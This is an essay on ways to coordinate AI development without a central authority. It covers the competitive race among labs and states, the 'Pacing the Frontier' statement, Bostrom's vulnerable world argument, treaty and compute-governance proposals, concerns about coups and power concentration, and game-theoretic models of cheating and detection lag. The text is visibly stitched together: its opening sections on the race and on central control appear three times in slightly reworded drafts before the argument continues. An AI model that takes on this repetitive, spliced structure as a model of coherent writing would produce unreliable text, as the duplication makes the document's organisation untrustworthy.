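# Coordination mechanisms for AI that avoid creating a central authority

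## The AI race and why a central authority is a disputed answer

Coordination mechanisms for AI are arrangements that let the companies and states building advanced AI limit or slow that work together. The need for them arises from a race in which each developer or state goes faster than it would like because it expects the others to go fast. The usual remedy is a central authority with power over everyone. Critics fear that authority about as much as they fear the race, and they look for arrangements that do without it, such as promises that bind only if others act too, inspections between rivals, shared control over computing hardware, and oversight by several bodies with none above the others.

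### Who is racing, and why nobody wants to slow alone

A few US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, lead the AI race, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek some months behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that US companies and policymakers fear that a country that slows down alone will hand the lead to China. There is also financial pressure to keep going, as roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, by Axios' estimate.

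The fullest account of the race from its participants is *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a short statement by employees of the leading AI companies. One copy lists 1,171 signatories and a later copy lists 1,386, among them Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need a way to gain time, they argue, but each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it.

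The signatories do not ask for a pause or say who should hold the governance tools. They disagree about who should hold them, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but hoped the tools would not sprawl. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Ilya Sutskever commented that the effort has to be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

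A company can slow down alone, at least briefly. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the first, most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), though Amodei also argued that voluntary steps are not enough and that only law would bring every company along. The blogger thezvi is less charitable in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example on the way, and that this draws the other companies into competing on both.

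The race between countries may leave more room to slow down than the signatories suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from US models and from methods that US companies have already proven. A US slowdown would leave them less to learn from, so the US could restrict its companies' computing power, lose part of its lead and probably keep the rest. I find this plausible for a slowdown but much less so for a halt, and a US lead over China doesn't help Anthropic if OpenAI keeps going.

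## The AI race and why a central authority is a disputed answer

Coordination mechanisms for AI let the companies and states that build advanced AI jointly limit or slow that work. They are needed because of a race in which each developer or state goes faster than it would like because it expects the others to go fast. The usual proposal is a single body with power over everyone. Critics fear that body about as much as they fear the race, so they look for alternatives, such as promises that bind only if others act too, inspections between rivals, shared control over computing hardware, and oversight by several bodies, none of which has authority over the rest.

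### Who is racing, and why nobody wants to slow alone

A few US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, lead the AI race, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek some months behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a fear, shared by US companies and policymakers, that slowing down alone would give China the lead. There is also financial pressure not to slow down, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

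In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. One copy lists 1,171 signatories and a later one lists 1,386, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They say society may therefore need a way to gain time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it.

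The signatories do not ask for a pause or say who should control the governance tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they differ on that question. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but hoped the tools would not sprawl. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Ilya Sutskever commented that the effort has to be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

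The claim that nobody can slow down alone is too strong if taken literally. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), though Amodei also argued that voluntary steps are not enough and that only law would bring every company along. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example on the way, and so draws its rivals further into the race.

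The race between countries may leave more room to slow down than the signatories suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from US models and from methods US companies have already proven. A US slowdown would give them less to learn from, so the US could restrict its companies' computing power, lose a sizeable part of its lead and probably keep the rest. This is a better argument for a slowdown than for a halt, and it does not address the risk to Anthropic if OpenAI keeps going. It also ignores the view of China, which has called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Any scheme that needs Chinese consent would therefore face suspicion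 from the start.

### From the race to central control

Advocates of a central authority argue that competitors who fear losing will take risks that none of them would take if they could decide together. Appeals to restraint fail because any competitor who heeds them falls behind. On this view, only a body with authority over all the competitors can stop them, by stopping them all at once, and if no such body exists, someone has to create it.

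The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He describes the present world as a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every dangerous act, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and many actors follow their own interests. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology such a world almost certainly suffers devastation, which he defines as the death of at least 15% of humanity or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

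One of his thought experiments closely resembles the AI race. In it, the scientists of the Manhattan Project calculate a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and ten more years of study would settle the question. They want to wait, but they fear that Hitler won't, so they might well go ahead. Incentives alone could lead them to risk a catastrophe that nobody wants.

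Better policing inside each country does not help here, since the states themselves are in the race. Bostrom thinks the case requires governance above states, strong enough to hold even where the temptation to break an agreement, or never to sign it, is very great. Such governance could simply prohibit the dangerous act and inspect as intrusively as necessary. As evidence that states will not manage this by themselves, he cites the Cold War, in which both superpowers accepted that they might annihilate each other and decades of effort still produced only limited disarmament. He adds that treaties take years to negotiate, while controls may be needed soon after everyone sees the danger, or even before.

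The nuclear record also offers some evidence that states can coordinate without a central authority. Bostrom himself partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no world government backed those treaties. The record suggests that bargaining among equals is slow and incomplete, but whether it is too slow for AI remains an open question.

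In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turn the general argument into a draft agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition governed by an Executive Council, with those two countries as its first members. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), a limit some existing models already exceed, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, high-end AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. States outside the coalition would face export controls and,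 if they continued their AI projects, sanctions and then unspecified measures to disrupt those projects.

The plan also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the plan's monitoring threshold. A body that polices only large clusters would therefore lose control, so it must either monitor ever smaller computers or control the research that makes them sufficient. Scher and colleagues choose the second option, though they say they don't like it.

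*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button", a system of chip registries, licences and hardware limits. The design runs into the same problem, and the paper's solution is to let regulators revise the thresholds quickly. This is sensible, but it also gives regulators wide discretion over what everyone else may build.

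### The case against one controller

Bostrom himself states the main objection, that a world order with one government has a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captures it, the regime might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. Capture and uncorrected error are the same weakness here, because people can't compare a bad rule with a better one elsewhere, as they could with several governments or companies. He also warns that a surveillance system built for emergencies is "turnkey totalitarianism", dangerous even if its builders never intend to use it that way, and he declines to say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and stresses the harm that too much reliance on governance can do.

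A controller can also be a tool for seizing power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the proposal to merge all Western work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI at human level in every domain) into one project. The merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could temper it anyway. It might well intensify the race with China, which could centralize in response. It would also remove rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. In a single project, a small group could more easily keep the best systems to itself or make them secretly loyal to particular people, and either would make a coup easier.

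The designers of such a project could include checks and balances, but Forethought doubts that these would last. Companies that compete for customers have to share their technology to survive, whereas a monopoly would share it only as a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse. Forethought's best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad", with great uncertainty. This argument is strongest against a central *developer*. A central regulator that builds nothing poses a smaller coup risk because it has no superhuman systems of its own, but it could still do harm if it can switch off every developer's hardware.

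Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a central regulator because he doubts its competence as well as because of its power. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, since developers update models almost weekly and new training methods have already bypassed thresholds that lawmakers wrote. He also thinks absolute control over AI development is unattainable, so governance should aim at "a modicum of order". He proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Developers who join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models, and competition among the bodies is meant to show which methods of oversight work.

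Supporters of centralization have a serious reply to these objections. They argue that when power is dispersed, nobody may be able to stop a dangerous step. Bostrom points out that if many actors can each take such a step independently, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Scher and colleagues also do not think that society can simply build defences fast enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker, and even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the new tools for a time before defenders catch up.

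They also argue that the charge of authoritarianism applies to the alternative. They concede that their agreement creates powers a government could abuse, but say that without it a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises a similar possibility, that the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government. If that is right, a race would not prevent central power and might instead determine who holds it.

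This last reply does show that leaving the race alone is dangerous, but not that the only alternative is a body above the racers. The original argument went from "nobody will stop alone" to "somebody must stop them all" and left out the possibility that the racers could stop one another. Whether they could depends on what each gains by cheating and how soon the others find out, which a simple model of payoffs can make precise.

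### What makes an authority central

Much of the dispute comes from people using the term "central authority" loosely. From here on, it means one body that can decide for unwilling parties and compel them to comply, and that they cannot leave or dismiss.

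## The AI race and why a central authority is a disputed answer

Coordination mechanisms for AI let the companies and states that build advanced AI limit or slow that work together. They are needed because of a race in which each developer or state goes faster than it would like because it expects the others to go fast. The usual remedy is a single body with power over everyone. Critics fear that body about as much as they fear the race, and they look for alternatives: promises that bind only if others act too, inspections between rivals, shared control over computing hardware, and oversight by several bodies, none of which has authority over the others.

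### Who is racing, and why nobody wants to slow alone

A few US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, lead the AI race, with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek some months behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a fear among US companies and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead. There is also financial pressure not to slow down, because by Axios' estimate roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the narrative about AI.

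Employees of the leading AI companies described the race in *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement published in July 2026. An early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and a later one lists 1,386, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need a way to gain time. But they write that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily stopping it.

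The signatories do not ask for a pause or say who should control the governance tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree on the second point. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed while hoping that the tools would not sprawl. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would rather see the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever commented that the effort has to be international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

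The claim that nobody can slow alone is too strong if taken literally. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), though Amodei also argued that voluntary steps are not enough and that only law would get every company to take part. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example on the way, and that this draws its rivals further into the race.

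The US may have more room to slow down without losing its lead over China than the signatories suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from US models and from methods that US companies have already proven. A US slowdown would give them less to learn from, so the US could restrict its companies' computing power, lose part of its lead and probably keep the rest. This argument supports a slowdown better than a halt, and Anthropic would still fall behind if it slowed down and OpenAI did not. It is also unclear how Beijing would respond. China has called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, so any scheme that needs Chinese consent would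 have to overcome that suspicion.

### From the race to central control

The argument for a central authority is that competitors who fear losing will take risks that none of them would take if they could decide together. Appeals to restraint fail because any competitor who heeds them falls behind. On this view, only a body with authority over all the competitors can stop them, because it can stop them all at once, and if no such body exists, someone has to create it.

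The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He describes the present world as a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every dangerous act, there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and a great many actors follow their own interests. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, a world like this almost certainly suffers devastation. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, only that nobody should be confident it is false.

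One of his thought experiments fits the AI race closely. Suppose the scientists of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not. That incentive alone might well have led them to go ahead and risk a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

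Better policing inside each country does little here, since the states themselves are among the racers. Bostrom thinks the case requires governance above states, strong enough to hold even when they are very tempted to break an agreement or never sign it. Such governance could simply prohibit the dangerous act and inspect as intrusively as necessary. As evidence that states will not manage this by themselves, he cites the Cold War, when decades of effort produced only limited disarmament even though both superpowers accepted that they might annihilate each other. He adds that treaties take years to negotiate, and that restraints may be needed soon after everyone sees the danger, or even before.

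The nuclear record offers evidence for both sides, though. Bostrom himself partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no world government backed those treaties. The record supports the claim that bargaining among equals is slow and incomplete, but it doesn't establish whether such bargaining is too slow for AI.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn the general argument into a draft treaty. The group, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The United States and China would lead a coalition under an Executive Council and be the council's first members. The coalition would measure training runs in FLOP, the number of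 arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a ceiling that some existing models already exceed, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (high-end AI chips; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. States outside the coalition would face export controls and, if they persisted, sanctions and then other measures to disrupt their projects.

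The plan also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the monitoring threshold. A body that polices only large clusters would then miss such models, so it must either monitor ever smaller computers or control the research that reduces the computation needed. Scher and colleagues choose to control the research, though they say they are not excited about it.

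*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button", a system of chip registries, licences and hardware limits. The design runs into the same problem, and the paper proposes letting regulators revise the thresholds quickly. That is sensible, but it also gives regulators wide discretion over what everyone else may build.

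### The case against one controller

Bostrom himself states the main objection, which is that a world order with one government has a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captures that government, it might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way. Error is as much of a worry as capture. With several governments or companies, people can compare a bad rule in one place with a better rule in another, but a single controller removes that comparison. Bostrom also warns that a surveillance system kept on standby for emergencies amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if its builders never intend to use it that way. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical. He doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears,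 and stresses the downsides of relying too much on governance.

Someone could also use a central authority to seize power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines a proposal to merge all Western work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI in all domains) into one project. The merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could temper that racing anyway. It might well intensify the race with China, which could centralize in response. It would also remove rivals with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. A small group within a single project could more easily keep the best systems to itself or make them secretly loyal to particular people, and either would make a coup easier.

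The designers of such a project could write in checks and balances, but Forethought doubts that these would last. A company that must compete for customers sells its best technology to survive, whereas a monopoly does so only as a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse. Forethought's best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad", with great uncertainty. The argument is strongest against a central *developer*. A regulator that builds no AI has no superhuman systems of its own to use against anyone, so the risk of a coup is smaller, but an agency that can switch off every developer's hardware could still do harm.

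Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a central authority on grounds of competence as well as power. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, because developers update their models almost weekly and new training methods have already bypassed thresholds that lawmakers wrote. He also considers absolute control over AI development unattainable, so he thinks governance should aim for "a modicum of order". He proposes that government authorize several private bodies to certify developers. These bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of checking, and developers who joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

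Supporters of centralization raise the serious objection that when power is dispersed, there may be no effective way to stop a dangerous step. Bostrom points out that if many actors can each take such a step independently, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. With ten developers and a 10% chance that any one of them goes ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Scher and colleagues also do not think that society can simply build defences and adapt. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker, and even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the new tools before defenders catch up.

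They also respond to the charge of authoritarianism. They concede that their agreement creates powers a government could abuse, but argue that without it a private company will probably build superintelligence, which perhaps one to ten people would control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises a similar possibility, that the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government. If that is right, a race does not protect against central power and may only determine who gets it.

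This is a good reply, but it shows only that leaving the race alone is dangerous, not that a body above the racers is the only alternative. The original argument's step from "nobody will stop alone" to "somebody must stop them all" leaves out the possibility that the racers could stop one another. Whether they can depends on what each gains by cheating and how soon the others find out, which a simple model of payoffs can make precise.

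### What makes an authority central

Much of the dispute depends on what "central authority" means, and people use the term loosely. In the strict sense, a central authority is one body that can decide for unwilling parties and compel them to comply, and that they can neither leave nor dismiss.

Few proposals give any body all of these powers in full, and a body can hold them over some parties and not others. On the Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, neither the United States nor China would have a superior, and either could make the council collapse by leaving. A smaller state may have no seat, and would face sanctions and disruption from the coalition if it stayed outside. The agreement is therefore close to a central authority for other states, even though it is a bargain between equals for the United States and China. Ball's certifiers would have much less power. Developers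 could decline to join, the government would oversee the certifiers, and the power to compel would stay with the government, which already has it.

A charter doesn't always show who has the power to compel others. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss hardware that could shut down a large cluster remotely once it passes a threshold. Whoever controls the shutdown signal can stop a developer without a court or an army, but that control need not belong to one body. Although Bostrom is interested in global government, he suggests a surveillance system that would run only with the permission of several independent stakeholders and would show each decision-maker only the information she legitimately needs. If that could work, several parties would share the power to compel.

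Any mechanism that claims to avoid a central authority therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it survives defection, in which a party breaks the agreed limit, openly or in secret, to gain on those who keep it. The second is who ends up with the power, in practice as well as on paper, to make decisions, enforce them and stay in place regardless. Ball's scheme puts no new body in command, but a developer determined to race can stay out of it and forgo the legal protection. Scher and colleagues' proposal would use inspectors, sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption against a party that cheats, but the same tools would make its council hard to refuse.

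## When an agreement holds without an enforcer

Rivals can hold each other to a limit without an enforcer if each expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Game theorists describe this situation with two simple games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The games are easy to confuse because everyone in both prefers mutual restraint to a race, but they require different remedies.

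### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table shows one developer's monthly payoff in arbitrary units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 5 | 1 |

Each side does better by racing, whether its rival paces itself (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced themselves.

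In a stag hunt, also known as an assurance game, each side is better off racing only if the other side races. Changing one number in the table is enough to produce this game.

| Stag hunt | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 2 | 1 |

A developer that expects its rival to pace now does best by pacing too. But a developer that fears its rival will race does best by racing, which brings 1 instead of 0. If p is the chance that the rival paces, pacing brings 3p on average and racing brings 1 + p, so pacing is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing brings 1 + 4p, which is always more than 3p, so racing is better however much a developer trusts its rival.

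Which mechanism can work depends on whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, reassurance is enough. A pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed removes the risk of pacing alone, and afterwards nobody gains by leaving. In a prisoner's dilemma, every signatory would gain by cheating as soon as the pledge took effect, so the parties also need a way to discover cheating and respond to it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse. If nobody knows which game the developers are in, it is safer to design for the prisoner's dilemma.

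Researchers disagree about which game fits AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the race as a stag hunt, with payoffs of 5 for each side if neither races, 3 for a side that races alone and 0 for the side it leaves behind, because even the winner of a race would face substantial risks. By contrast, in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the advantage of arriving first is so large that both sides race even though each expects to end up worse off for it. A voluntary pause is unlikely to help in that model because it doesn't change the payoffs.

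*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how both games can arise from one model. Two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and fear a rival's victory more than losing control of the AI, racing is the only stable outcome. As the harm from losing control increases, a mutual pause can also become stable, provided each side trusts the other. If the harm is great enough, both pause whatever the other does. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its most useful point may be that perceived harms matter, so two governments could look at the same technology and believe they are in different games.

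### How quickly the others must find out

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, pacing can last if the same parties face the same choice repeatedly, because a developer that cheats today risks losing the others' restraint later.

Suppose a group of developers choose every month whether to pace or race. Each gets c = 3 a month if all pace and r = 1 if all race. A developer that races in secret gets d = 5 a month until the others find out, after a detection lag of L months. From then on, everyone races permanently. Each developer values a payoff next month δ times as much as the same payoff this month, where δ is between 0 and 1.

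Pacing for good is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). Cheating brings d for L months and r afterwards, which adds up to [d(1 − δ^L) + rδ^L]/(1 − δ). Pacing is at least as good as cheating when

c ≥ d(1 − δ^L) + rδ^L,

which rearranges to

**δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − r) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.**

At δ = 0.9, the agreement holds only if the others discover cheating within six months. Pacing indefinitely is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if it stays secret for six months and 30.9 if it stays secret for seven. At δ = 0.8, the others must discover it within three months.

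*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) gives the same condition for a lag of one period, with only a sketch of a proof, and assumes that an audit catches 80% of the defections it examines. Detection could be much less reliable in the running example. At δ = 0.9, it is enough for the others to have a constant chance of about 11% of discovering the cheating each month. The average lag is then nine months, longer than the limit of six for a fixed lag, because the chance of early discovery deters a cheat more than the chance of late discovery tempts it. Inspectors could detect cheating by working alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, as in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*.

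Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues note. Suppose two developers, with δ = 0.9 and a six-month lag, each either race from the start or pace until they discover that the other is racing. If both pace, each gets 30 in total. If both race, each gets 10. If only one races from the start, it gets 28.7 and its rival gets 5.3. Each developer does best by matching its rival's choice, so mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable outcomes.

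The detection lag determines how much trust rivals need to begin. With a six-month lag, a developer must think its rival is about 79% likely to pace. The figure falls to 23% with a three-month lag and 6% with a one-month lag. Fast detection can therefore make up for most of the trust that rivals lack. This fits earlier research described in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026). Friedman and colleagues found that players cooperate more when they can react to each other faster, and Fudenberg and colleagues proved that cooperation can in principle survive delays in observation.

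### When a short lead decides everything

The weight δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next month in which the others can still respond. If a developer thinks that each month carries a 20% chance of someone gaining an unassailable lead, its δ can be at most 0.8. At a 50% chance, discovery within one month is only just enough to deter cheating, and above 50% nothing in the example deters it. Askell and colleagues similarly think that very fast progress would make AI development more like a game that the companies play once.

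A serious objection is that once a cheat has a decisive lead, the others can no longer punish it. If six months of secret work are enough to win for good, discovery in the seventh month comes too late, even if it was certain.

To hold without an enforcer, an agreement must stop developers early enough that a secret project would need longer to reach a decisive lead than the others would need to discover it and respond. If discovery takes three months and the others need two more to restart their own work, a secret project running at full speed must need more than five months to get from the limit to a decisive lead.

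That is the right reply, but it is hard to put into practice. The economist Gan shows why in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), using a model of two countries that pause together. In the model, AI speeds up its own development. Progress from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months at full speed, but the second half of that progress takes only about three months, so a limit set at the halfway point would look cautious but leave very little time.

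The time available also shrinks during the pause, because computing power keeps growing, so a secret project that starts later can run faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 after two years. Gan also assumes the countries pay for monitoring. Once the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. Between equal countries, the agreement could last about a year if a decisive lead took twelve months' worth of progress, but it could never begin if six months' worth were enough.

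Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But the shrinking comes from the growth of computing power, which suggests that a limit on training alone would be weaker than one that also stopped the parties from adding chips. In the example, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

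The threat to race again must also be one that developers would carry out. In the running example they would, since a developer gets 1 from racing and 0 from standing still. But developers who believe that a race will probably end in catastrophe may prefer to stay paused, and a cheat who knows this has little to fear. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% over a three-year joint pause, the leader would not retaliate during the first six months. An agreement becomes possible only after safety research has made a race more survivable. Fear of catastrophe makes an agreement more attractive but weakens the threat that protects it, which is a reason to look for punishments that do less harm to the punisher.

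### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race with no agreements. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The higher µ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, and at e = 1 the team considers that success as bad as a disaster. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 2 and e = 1.

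| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here. So does information about rivals' capability, because a leader that knows a rival is close will cut corners to stay ahead. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, since the winner is more likely to be a team that had no need to take risks. The result about information is a problem for schemes that rely on openness. Because it concerns capability and not compliance, it suggests that rivals should learn whether the others are keeping to a limit, but as little as possible about how close the others are.

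*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines when sanctions help. In its model, two developers race for a prize, and each can skip precautions to save money and move faster. When skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers take precautions without being made to if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they skip precautions although both would do better if they both took them. Below 33%, both do better by taking the risk.

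Sanctions on all unsafe work can hold developers back where the risk is low, and a regulator may not know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues modelled an alternative in which developers offer each other a commitment to work safely, and only those who commit and then cheat are sanctioned. If a partner refuses to commit, committed developers also skip precautions, so refusing brings no advantage over them. In simulations where developers copy more successful strategies, this preserved risk-taking at low risk and led to less unsafe work at intermediate risk than weak blanket sanctions did. But when punishing a cheater slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers committed and then worked unsafely.

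The case against blanket sanctions depends heavily on the assumption that the only loss in a disaster is the risk-taker's winnings. A 30% chance of disaster that may be an acceptable business risk under that assumption would be outrageous if the disaster harmed everyone else.

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation: trust in the others, a high payoff from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from cheating and a large shared loss if everyone defects. The running example gives a rough idea of their relative weight. At δ = 0.9, raising the payoff from joint pacing from 3 to 4 extends the longest tolerable lag from 6 months to 13. Cutting the cheat's payoff from 5 to 4 extends it to 10. Cutting the payoff from a race from 1 to 0 extends it to 8, but retaliation then yields no more than standing still. A larger loss from pacing alone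 does not affect the lag, but it raises the trust developers need to begin.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice that everyone can recognise. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies can cooperate partially, defect without meaning to or disagree about what an agreement requires. Mistakes are serious when the punishment is permanent. In the running example, a 5% monthly chance that a false alarm restarts the race would reduce the value of pacing from 30 to about 24. A milder punishment would make mistakes less harmful but would also deter less.

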